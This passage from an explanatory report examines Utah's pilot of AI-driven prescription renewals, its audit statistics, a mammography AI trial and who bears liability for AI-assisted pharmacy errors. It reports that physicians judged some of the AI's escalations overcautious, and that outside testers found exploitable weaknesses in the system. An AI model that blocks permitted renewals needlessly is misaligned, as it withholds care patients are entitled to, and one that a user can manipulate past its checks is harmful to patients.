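4. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI recommends a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they conflict or suggest a complication, it escalates the request, which means passing the decision to a physician.

Patients can ask for a physician at any point. The AI may not start a medicine or change a dose, and patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

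Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, examines the pilot in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The pilot began with 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list leaves out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The list includes apixaban but not methotrexate. The state has since removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache remedies.

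The exclusion for laboratory monitoring is not absolute. The list includes apixaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone, and the office proposes requiring recent blood tests for both in the same memorandum.

The 83-year-old woman on apixaban could pass through all four steps with the wrong dose. Her bottle, her Surescripts record and her own answers would all show 5 mg, because that is what her doctor prescribed. The agreement does not specifically require the AI to ask her weight. The office's proposed safeguards for apixaban include questions about bleeding before every refill, a physician visit at about day 90 and a physician's review twice a year after that. The questions might not reveal the error until she bled, though the physician would probably learn her weight at the visit.

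### Which 250 cases count

The original agreement reduces physician review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In phase two, which follows the first 250 cases, physicians would still review every case, but a patient might already have taken the tablets. Some accounts skip this phase and describe the system as fully autonomous after the first 250 cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company would check only 10% of cases in phase two, which conflicts with the agreement.

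Sources also disagree about what the number 250 counts. In the agreement, it is the total number of patients, whereas Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, reported in January that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the state has replaced the total with a separate threshold of 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines, and that the office must still approve the move to phase two.

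Counting by group is stricter, but a group can include very different drugs. The formulary puts cetirizine, a hay fever tablet, in the same "Inflammation/Pain" class as the steroid prednisone. If the state uses these classes as its groups, 250 cetirizine renewals could qualify prednisone for lighter review before the AI had handled any prednisone requests.

In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. But in October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, described a physician approving every recommendation. The agreement's first 12 months ended that month, and it could continue only with a new decision by the office. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026)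 reported on 4 November that the state had kept the program. As of December 2026, the pilot probably remains in phase one, although it is unclear whether the state has formally extended it.

### The first five months as 1,000 requests

In May, Utah published percentages from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare cautions that the sample was small and that the data came from Doctronic's own physicians. Applied to 1,000 requests, the percentages look like this:

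| AI's response | Requests | Physicians agreed | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend renewal | 720 | 655 | 65 (wanted more information) |
| Escalate | 280 | 193 | 87 (thought the AI overcautious) |

A second physician reviewed the 65 cases in which the first wanted more information. At least one of the two accepted 97% of the renewals the AI recommended, so the second physician accepted about 43 of the 65 and shared the first's doubts about the other 22. This procedure could only raise the agreement rate, because the second physician did not review the 655 renewals the first had accepted and might have objected to some of them.

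The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This suggests that the AI behaves much like another reviewer, but it does not show that the AI or the reviewers are right.

Software can have a high agreement rate and still be useless as a safeguard. If 950 of 1,000 requests are suitable for renewal, software that approves everything will agree with a physician who is always right 95% of the time and miss all 50 unsuitable requests. In Utah, the physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI fails to ask about a patient's weight, the physician may also miss a problem that the weight would have revealed, and the case will count as agreement.

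The American College of Physicians (2026) made a similar point in a June letter to the licensing board. It wants independent evidence on whether the AI misses important problems, wrongly approves or refuses renewals, or serves some groups of patients worse than others. It also warns of automation bias, which could affect physicians who see the AI's recommendation before deciding.

Disagreement does not prove danger either. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that Doctronic had rated the disagreements between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. That is mildly reassuring, but to report one, someone would have to connect a fall or a bleed with a renewal weeks earlier. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

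### What 250 clean cases can rule out

Even 250 cases without harm would not rule out a worrying rate of harm. The true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (0.988²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05), by the same reasoning as for the 300 clean audits in the earlier example.

At the upper limit of 1.2%, 10,000 renewals would include 120 harmful ones. This limit holds only if the reviewing physicians recognise every harmful decision. If they recognise only half, it doubles to about 2.4%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases with no harmful decisions, even if reviewers miss nothing.

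The 250 cases also have to come from the same system that will later work alone. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overcautious escalations. If the tuned system approved all 87 of those requests and 5% of the 193 justified escalations, about 10 more patients in every 1,000 would get a renewal that should have gone to a physician, and reviewers could not detect this from the earlier clean record.

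Utah's officials seem aware of this risk. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, they call overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and say they are in no rush to reduce it. The article also describes Mello's warning about "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to an accepted product with less scrutiny than the product first received.

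### The case for removing the physician's review

Supporters of autonomous renewals rely on an argument with four premises:

1. Most renewals are routine.
2. Delays in renewing prescriptions harm patients.
3. A physician's review of a routine renewal adds little.
4. The AI can recognise the exceptions and escalate them.
5. Therefore, the AI should renew the rest without prior review.

In its proposal to the state, Doctronic argues that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, or after a standard set of questions. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the pilot only after it had started, countered in April that every refill requires reassessment, because patients may otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately.

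The state refused a day later. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that the AI does reassess patients by checking for side effects, interactions, allergies and continued benefit. Both sides have a point, because most renewals probably change nothing, but someone has to ask the right questions to find the prescriptions that should change. The claim that renewals are routine therefore depends heavily on how well the AI recognises exceptions.

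The claim about delays has better support, though faster renewals could achieve less than the usual figures suggest. The Utah office's memorandum cites estimates that missed medicines are linked to about 125,000 US deaths a year and that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. But according to Technology Networks, the legal scholars Sara Gerke and I. Glenn Cohen and their co-author Ravi Parikh point out that people also miss medicines because of cost, side effects, complicated regimens and poor understanding. Faster renewals don't solve these problems. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, replies that the company can at least remove one obstacle.

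Patients can also get much of that benefit while physicians keep reviewing renewals. They can already submit a request at midnight without booking an appointment, so ending physician review would only save them the wait for approval. If someone is about to run out, a Utah pharmacist can dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled medicine on file, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. When the state published its status report, it had no robust evidence of the pilot's benefits because it planned to measure most of them in later phases.

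It is harder to settle whether the physician's review adds much. The Utah office says ordinary renewals often go through a queue, where a doctor covering for a colleague gives each one limited attention. An AI that questions every patient may well be more thorough. The American College of Physicians responds that reviewers in the pilot wanted more information about some of the renewals the AI recommended, which is a reason to keep the reviewers.

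State officials gave physician review of every decision as their reason for refusing to suspend the pilot. In the memorandum, they also gave it as one reason for encouraging patients, but not requiring them, to share their full health records. Both arguments are much weaker once renewals reach the pharmacy before a physician sees them. A trial that randomly assigned requests to prior review or no prior review would show what the physicians contribute. Utah's pilot will not provide that comparison because its phases run one after another.

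The five-month results give a rough idea of how well the AI recognises exceptions. If the first physicians were right about all 65 renewals they questioned, 258 requests needed a physician (193 + 65), and the AI escalated 75% of them. If they were right about only the 22 that the second physicians also questioned, the total was 215 (193 + 22), and the AI escalated 90%. Neither figure includes problems that both the AI and the physicians missed.

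Some exceptions cannot be seen in a text conversation. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) notes that the AI cannot measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. The Utah office acknowledges that Surescripts shows what a patient collected, but not their laboratory results or why a doctor changed a treatment. It also says that the missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is the setting of the pilot. Patients may also lie. Outside testers found weaknesses that a determined user might exploit, although fixed blocks prevent the system from supplying controlled drugs.

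### The dispute over federal review

Utah can waive only its own rules. Gerke, Cohen and Parikh see two possible conflicts with federal law. If the AI is a medical device, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would normally have to authorise it before use, and the agency does not appear to have done so. Federal law also requires refills to be authorised by a "practitioner licensed by law", which Gerke interprets to mean a human. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would allow AI to qualify as a practitioner under certain conditions.

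Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The Utah office says that its agreements do not affect the FDA's authority and that every refill carries the name of a licensed physician, who approves it either directly or through a protocol for the AI. That answer to Gerke is much stronger in phase one than in phase three, when the named physician may never see the request.

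The FDA has not intervened so far. It told Politico in January that the matter was outside its purview, and Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the agency had signalled no plan to act. Its inaction does not mean it has found the system safe or legal. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, told Politico that the agency might defer to the state or might later require the company to comply. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) notes that Utah's newer agreements likewise give relief only from state enforcement.

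### What the pharmacist still has to check

The pharmacist still does the clinical review and product verification. Under the agreement, renewals from the AI are labeled as such, and a pharmacist can refer any of them to a Doctronic physician through a direct line that the company must provide.

The Utah office says it designs these pilots to change pharmacists' work as little as possible. But pharmacists will have more responsibility even if their tasks stay the same, because in phase two the pharmacist will be the only professional to consider a renewal before the patient receives the medication. For the woman on apixaban, the last chance to correct the dose may be when the pharmacist asks her weight at the counter.

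A pharmacist who sees an "AI" label on a prescription renewal knows to be careful but not what to check. The renewal would be more useful if it included the patient's answers, the date of the last kidney test and a note of anything the AI could not confirm. The pharmacist could then spend a minute on what is missing instead of repeating every question.

The state plans to track how often pharmacists escalate renewals. A low rate could mean that the renewals are good or that pharmacists are too busy to question them, so the state would also have to review some of the renewals that pharmacists let through.

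### A trial that moved the second reader

Researchers in the MASAI breast-screening trial delegated to AI more cautiously. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the trial's full results. The researchers randomly assigned women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI, in which the AI first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the AI's score and its marks on suspicious areas. Using AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

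The main outcome was interval cancer, which is cancer that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. Together with the cancers found at screening, it gives the sensitivity:

| | AI and one or two radiologists | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with AI found more cancers without more false alarms. Interval cancers were 12% less common, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial gives good evidence that screening with AI was not much worse at preventing interval cancers, and weaker evidence that it was better. Screening found 76 more cancers with AI, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing tumours that would not have caused symptoms before the next round.

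At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, so the results do not support removing radiologists altogether. The AI determined how much human attention each case received. A pharmacy could copy this design by having one pharmacist check every prescription and a second pharmacist also check those the AI rates as high risk.

The researchers' measure of success is just as useful, because an interval cancer shows up whether or not the radiologist agreed with the AI. Utah could similarly assign renewals at random to different levels of review, then compare hospital admissions and errors that doctors find at the next visit. Serious harm from a renewal is probably rare, so such a trial would need many thousands of patients.

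### When to hand over a task

Removing prior review adds harm in proportion to three things:

added harm = errors that review would have stopped × share that nobody corrects in time × average harm from each

Against this, a health system can count the delays it avoids, the clinical time it frees and the mistakes that reviewers would have introduced. The formula also suggests what to ask before delegating a task. Severity determines the last term. The middle term depends on whether someone would notice an error and whether its effects are reversible. Three drugs from Doctronic's list show how much the answers vary:

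| Renewal | Possible harm from a wrong renewal | Would someone notice in time? | Is it reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cetirizine (hay fever) | Drowsiness | Usually, because the patient feels it | Yes, by stopping |
| Lisinopril (blood pressure) | Dizziness, kidney trouble or high potassium | Not always without a blood test | Usually, if caught early |
| Apixaban (stroke prevention) | Serious bleeding, or a stroke if the dose is too low | Perhaps not until the harm occurs | Often not |

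Cetirizine is a good candidate for autonomous renewal. Lisinopril might be one for patients with a recent blood pressure reading and blood test. Apixaban renewals should still require prior review for now. Because interrupting the drug can cause a stroke, patients also need a short emergency supply whenever the review takes time.

These answers matter more than whether a prescription is new. In October 2026 Utah let another company, Nolla Health, use AI to prescribe acne treatments for the first time. HealthDay reports that the pilot covers eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Patients can see these effects and stop treatment, so a new prescription for an acne cream may be safer to delegate than a renewal of apixaban.

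Testing escalation reduces the first term, the number of errors. Before physicians stop reviewing Nolla's prescriptions in advance, the AI must agree with them at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops", cases that must go to a physician. But the first phase covers only 100 patients. If five of them have a hard stop, a system that misses 45% of hard stops still has a 5% chance of catching all five (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). A company should therefore also test its system on several hundred simulated patients with known hard stops, including some who forget a medicine or give a wrong answer.

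*What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?* (Mesko, 2026) adds that companies need to keep monitoring these systems after deployment, especially when the underlying models change. An audit's sample size limits what it can find. If an AI renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% of them are harmful, a physician who reviews a random 5% has about a 60% chance of seeing no harmful renewals in a given month (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.60). Over a year, the audit would almost certainly find some, but about 114 of the 120 harmful renewals would go unreviewed.

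Auditors can find more harm by concentrating on risky cases. If 100 of the monthly renewals are for high-risk drugs and include half of the harmful ones, 100 reviews spread at random would find about one harmful renewal a month. Using 80 of them on high-risk drugs and 20 on the rest would find about four. The 20 other reviews are still necessary because they can expose unexpected problems.

An audit that only rereads the AI's conversations will miss what the AI missed, so the auditor should also phone some patients and obtain their medical records. After a substantial software update, physicians should resume reviewing every case until the new version has its own track record. The state can end the Doctronic agreement at any time, but it should decide in advance which findings would lead it to do so. For a drug like apixaban, one serious bleed after the AI missed a low weight or failing kidneys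 should be enough to restore prior review of every renewal.

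## Who answers when an AI-assisted decision is wrong

Under Utah's plan, every renewal carries a physician's name, though patients would receive some renewals that the physician had not yet seen. The name gives an injured patient someone to blame, but it does not settle who caused a mistake or who should pay for it. A person or company causally contributed to the harm if it would not have happened had they acted differently. Professional accountability is the duty to justify one's conduct to a regulator, which can restrict or end a career. Legal liability is an obligation to compensate the patient.

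### One missed interaction

In the earlier example, a patient who gets methotrexate from a hospital brings her pharmacy a prescription for trimethoprim. Suppose she is in England and the pharmacy's record mentions the methotrexate only in a typed note. Her GP prescribed the trimethoprim for a urinary infection without checking her hospital medicines. Together, the drugs can stop her bone marrow from making enough blood cells.

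The pharmacy's AI checks trimethoprim against the medicines the pharmacy has dispensed. It does not read notes, so it marks the prescription as safe. Head office expects pharmacists to release such prescriptions in about 15 seconds. The pharmacist approves this one without opening the note, and ten days later the woman is in hospital with a serious infection.

| | Causal contribution | Professional accountability | Possible legal liability in England |
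|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | Approved without opening the note | To the pharmacy regulator, for the decision | Negligence, if a competent pharmacist would have opened it |
| Employer | Chose the software and set the pace | To the same regulator, for running a safe pharmacy | For its employee's negligence and for its own |
| Vendor | Sold software that ignores notes | None, although a device regulator may have powers over the product | Negligence or breach of contract |
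| Prescriber | Did not check for methotrexate | To the doctors' regulator | Negligence |

These contributions do not add up to 100%, because any one of the four could have prevented the whole injury. English civil courts usually ask whether, more likely than not, the patient would have escaped harm if the defendant had acted properly. Suppose the employer had tested its pharmacists with planted errors, and they caught 30% of interactions like this one in 15 seconds and 80% in 90 seconds. Out of 100 pharmacists, 70 would miss it at the faster pace. If extra time never makes anyone do worse, 50 of those 70 would catch it at the slower one:

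(80 − 30) ÷ (100 − 30) ≈ 71%

So the time limit probably made the difference, but the same reasoning could help the vendor. If pharmacists act on only 40% of the software's interaction warnings, the vendor can argue that a warning would probably have changed nothing. A product that gives so many false alarms that staff stop reading its warnings would then be easier to defend when it misses a real danger. A court would consider this pharmacist and this prescription as well as the averages, but without test results it would have little evidence beyond what the people involved remember.

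### What the pharmacy regulator expects

The General Pharmaceutical Council (GPhC) regulates pharmacists and pharmacies in Great Britain. Its position statement, *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in pharmacy* (2026), makes pharmacists personally accountable for all decisions and actions when they use AI. They must understand a tool's limitations, be trained to use it, review its outputs for accuracy and bias, and be ready to explain how they used their judgment.

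A pharmacist can be accountable for a decision without being at fault. The woman's pharmacist might be able to justify the decision if nobody had told the staff that the software ignored notes. The defence would be much weaker if the pharmacist had seen the software miss a note before and said nothing, because the GPhC also expects professionals to raise concerns about AI errors and risks. Pharmacy Magazine warns that AI-related errors could lead to fitness-to-practise investigations. It adds that locums, who fill in at different pharmacies, may have little time to learn each system.

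Owners must also check that an AI tool is safe and suitable before using it, assess its risks, train staff and monitor the tool. They must be able to show inspectors that they have done this. In the woman's case, an inspector could reasonably ask why the owner bought a checker that does not read notes. The GPhC does not regulate AI products or assess their clinical safety. It can discipline the pharmacist and act against the pharmacy, but it has no such power over the vendor.

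### Why the claim may stop at the pharmacist

The woman would most likely sue for negligence. She would have to show that someone owed her a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard, and so caused her injury. Evidence that other pharmacists also approve cleared prescriptions without reading notes would help the defence but might not be enough. Chambers' *What are the risks of using AI in pharmacy* says courts may still examine whether a practice that some professionals support withstands logical analysis. In the United States, Pharmacy Times' *Carefully consider ethical implications of artificial intelligence use in pharmacy* refers to a similar "reasonable professional" standard and a lack of clear legal frameworks for AI.

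A patient does not have to sue everyone who contributed to a wrong decision. Chambers points out that the patient might sue only the pharmacist. The pharmacist and their insurer would then have to decide whether to seek a contribution from the AI company, which would be costly and difficult. They would need to know what the software did and why, and the company holds most of that information.

Suing the vendor directly is also hard. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, but Phillips (2026) reports in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* that courts in England and Wales have held that software is not a "product" under the Act. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group, thinks the Act would cover AI built into a physical product, so a patient might have a stronger claim over AI inside a dispensing robot than over the same AI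 supplied as software. Phillips notes that the law is not fully settled and that the Law Commission plans to review it.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, by contrast, treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It allows courts to presume a defect in some cases where the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove.

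When the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare asked for evidence, 761 people and organisations responded. Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare* reports that between 77% and 88% of respondents across all groups thought the UK's legal framework for liability was insufficient or had significant gaps. People with a complaint may be more likely to respond, but the agreement among patients, clinicians and companies is still notable.

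### The liability sink

A liability sink is a person who is blamed for an error they had no means to prevent. At the Pharmacy Show in Birmingham on 11 October 2026, Mark DasGupta, director of professional development at the Pharmacists' Defence Association, said that pharmacists risk becoming "liability sinks" while AI regulation is at an early stage (Bone, 2026, *Pharmacists could become AI 'liability sinks', warns Pharmacists’ Defence Association*). The show had advertised his session as covering a growing gap between professional responsibility and control of the system.

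The Pharmacists' Defence Association (PDA) is connected with a trade union and provides its members with indemnity insurance, so it has an interest in seeing others bear the cost. It gave the same warning in an earlier response to government plans for AI regulation, saying that frontline pharmacists could take the blame for AI systems chosen by their employers. But Medical Protection, which defends doctors, describes the same problem. In a paper quoted by Phillips, it argues that clinicians could face a negligence claim for rejecting good AI advice and become a liability sink by following bad advice.

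There is a good case for keeping a named professional responsible. A patient can ask a pharmacist what happened, and a regulator can demand an answer. AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, so nobody can sue or discipline the software. A pharmacist who must answer for a decision also has a reason to open the note or phone the GP. If a dozen organisations share responsibility, each can blame the others, which delays an answer for the patient.

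Many professionals agree that clinicians should remain accountable for AI-assisted decisions. One recommendation published by Harvard Medical School is that clinicians should remain legally responsible for patient care. According to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the Commission's evidence, healthcare professionals wanted to keep clinical accountability, although there was strong consensus that responsibility should not rest with a single person or institution. In August, even the PDA (2026) stated in its guidance that pharmacists remain accountable for decisions influenced by AI and must keep active oversight.

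The dispute is therefore mostly about how far that accountability should extend. The argument from incentives works only when the pharmacist is able to respond to them. The threat of a lawsuit may persuade a pharmacist with two minutes to use them well, but it cannot give a pharmacist 90 seconds instead of 15 or make the software read notes. Only the employer and the vendor can change those things, and they have less reason to if the pharmacist's insurer pays. It makes sense to keep a named pharmacist who answers for the decision, and to hold others responsible for the conditions in which the pharmacist made it.

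### What the National Commission recommended

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. Its chair was Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers on the Kenyan trial of AI Consult. The Commission published its report, *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework*, on 10 September 2026.

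techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted* proposes shared responsibility as the answer to the liability sink, on the principle that nobody should be left responsible for something they cannot understand, control or act on. Leaving the woman's pharmacist responsible would breach this principle on at least two counts, because the pharmacist had no control over the software and almost no time to act.

Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* reports that 11 of the National Commission's 44 recommendations concern shared responsibility and safe management. Recommendation 28 calls for contracts that clearly divide duties, including risk controls, between manufacturers and healthcare providers. Recommendation 33 makes providers responsible for preparing their staff to use AI. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* quotes the Commission's hope that better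 contracts would stop frontline staff being "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". The Commission also wants health organisations to work together so patients who receive substandard care have access to redress.

Recommendation 28 is weaker than it looks, because a contract can allocate responsibility clearly and still be unfair. For example, a vendor could write that "the pharmacist verifies every output and accepts full responsibility", and a small pharmacy may have little power to refuse.

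Other recommendations would affect vendors more directly. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes continuous monitoring, stronger enforcement powers, and staged authorisation, in which a new model works under close supervision before it gets fuller approval. According to HTN, the Commission is concerned that manufacturers themselves place many AI products in Class I, the lowest-risk category, which leaves their risks and benefits poorly understood. Some may need more scrutiny before use.

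Pharmacy bodies and regulators welcomed the report without saying who should pay when something goes wrong. Tase Oputu, president of the Royal College of Pharmacy, called for clear accountability and said AI should support professional judgment, not replace it. The chair of the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the professional regulators, said professionals need clarity about what is expected of them. NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the NHS, published guidance on how its schemes treat AI. The editorial *Pharmacists must not be trapped by the promise of AI efficiencies* (Marshall, 2026) was less enthusiastic, noting that The Pharmaceutical Journal had asked for the same clarity more than 18 months earlier.

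The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026), five days before DasGupta gave his warning. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) explains that this does not immediately change the law. The MHRA plans a working group to clarify the responsibilities of manufacturers, providers, professionals and regulators, and has promised a detailed roadmap by spring 2027. If the woman were harmed in December 2026, the old rules would still apply to her and her pharmacist.

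### A person present, or a person who can catch errors

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the most detailed legal rule on human oversight, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able, as appropriate, to understand the system's capacities and limitations, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

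Software that checks prescriptions for interactions probably falls within these rules. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that such software can be a medical device, and AI medical devices that need outside assessment count as high-risk. But the rules do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a start date of 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this by up to a year.

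Article 14 requires much more than having someone present. Employers could hardly call oversight effective if pharmacists had no time for it. But the Act sets no minimum catch rate and does not specifically require testing with planted errors. An employer might try to satisfy the part on automation bias with a training course, but the first trial by Qazi and colleagues suggests this would not be enough.

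US law uses human review to decide which software is exempt from regulation as a medical device. Decision support that analyses medical images or signals does not qualify for the exemption. Other software can qualify if it displays or analyses medical information, supports a professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. The last condition is meant to keep professionals from relying primarily on the software.

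The FDA's latest guidance on this exemption, issued in January 2026, is more permissive than the 2022 version. The agency no longer intends to enforce device rules against software merely because it gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. To support independent review, the agency recommends plainly describing the software's logic and data, and displaying the patient information it used and any that was missing.

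The woman's pharmacist would have nothing to review in a message that said only "no interactions found", whereas "Checked against two medicines dispensed here; notes not read" would show what still needed checking. The FDA also considers software for urgent decisions unsuitable for the exemption, because clinicians would not have time to review its reasoning. But this test concerns the software's intended use, not how fast an employer makes people work. The trimethoprim prescription could have waited a few minutes, so a 15-second target from head office would not by itself affect the exemption.

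The exemption lets a clinician's review replace the FDA's. It requires the developer to intend and enable that review, but not to provide evidence that reviewing clinicians catch the software's mistakes.

| Rule or principle | Does it require a person? | Does it require evidence that the person catches errors? |
|---|---|---|
| GPhC statement, 2026 | Yes, a pharmacist must review outputs | No, but owners must show training and monitoring |
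| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, someone competent with authority to intervene | Not through a specified test, but oversight must be effective |
| FDA exemption, 2026 guidance | The software must let a professional review its basis | No |
| PDA guidance, 2026 | Yes, with active oversight | No |
| National Commission's principle, 2026 | Not in every case | Not directly, but the person must be able to understand, control or act |

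The Commission's principle comes closest to addressing the right question, but it is not yet an enforceable rule. The GPhC could make the quickest improvement without new legislation. Its inspectors already look for evidence of staff competence and monitoring, so they could ask a pharmacy owner how many planted errors the pharmacists catch when working at their normal pace.

Professional bodies also have good reasons to care about having a pharmacist present. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Proposed standards for responsible and superintendent pharmacists ‘risk patient safety’* (2026) reports that the PDA wanted new standards to prohibit authorisations that would enable remote supervision. A pharmacist on the premises can inspect the tablets and talk to the patient, although the woman's pharmacist was on the premises too.

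### What a fair allocation needs

Responsibility should follow what each party knew, what it could change, and whether it had a realistic chance to prevent the error. Small changes to the woman's case would then move most of the blame:

| What the investigation finds | Who should bear most of the responsibility |
|---|---|
| The AI warned about methotrexate, and the pharmacist had time to read the warning but dismissed it | Pharmacist |
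| The vendor had explained that the software ignores notes, but the employer did not tell its staff | Employer |
| The vendor knew that customers relied on the software to read notes and did not correct them | Vendor |
| The GP's own system showed a clear warning about methotrexate, and the GP ignored it | Prescriber, though the pharmacy should still have caught it |

To distinguish these cases, investigators need records of the exact output the pharmacist saw, the software's version, the data it used, any warnings it suppressed and the vendor's list of known faults. They also need the length of the queue and the number of staff on duty. A log that recorded only "approved after 12 seconds" would be evidence against the pharmacist without showing why the check was so short.

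These records must last long enough to be useful. The EU AI Act requires organisations to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, but people usually have three years to bring an injury claim in England and under the EU's new directive. If the woman's lawyers asked for the log after a year, an organisation that kept logs for only six months would already have deleted it.

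For a pharmacy that handles 1,300 prescriptions a week, raising the check from 15 to 90 seconds would take another 27 hours of pharmacist time a week. Spending the extra time only on the riskiest tenth of prescriptions, such as new medicines for patients on methotrexate, would take less than three. To identify those patients, the pharmacy would first have to move hospital medicines from typed notes into the medicines list. An employer that rejects both options should accept responsibility for the errors pharmacists miss because of the pace it sets.

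Training should cover the faults of the particular system. A locum needs to know that the software ignores notes, for example, but does not need to know how neural networks work. A one-page list of known faults and a few practice cases would be a start, and planted errors could show whether the list and cases work. The Royal College of Pharmacy's policy, described in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *PDA becomes latest pharmacy body to publish AI guidance* (2026), is that staff should get time as well as opportunities to develop AI skills.

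Vendors should state which data their software reads, tell customers promptly about faults and changes, and supply logs after an incident. They should also report how often the software misses errors and how often it raises false alarms. Both figures matter because a vendor liable for missed interactions but not for false alarms could protect itself by warning about everything. Contracts should not let a vendor pass on liability for faults it knew about and did not disclose. Independent pharmacies can't easily negotiate such terms alone, so the NHS or a professional body should publish a standard contract.

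The patient should not have to wait for compensation while these parties argue. The employer's insurer could pay her first and then recover a share from the vendor or the GP's insurer. English employers are already liable for their employees' negligence, but that rule may not cover self-employed locums, so the arrangement would need to include them explicitly. The pharmacist would still have to explain the decision to the regulator, and the vendor would face a claim from an insurer with the money and records to pursue it.
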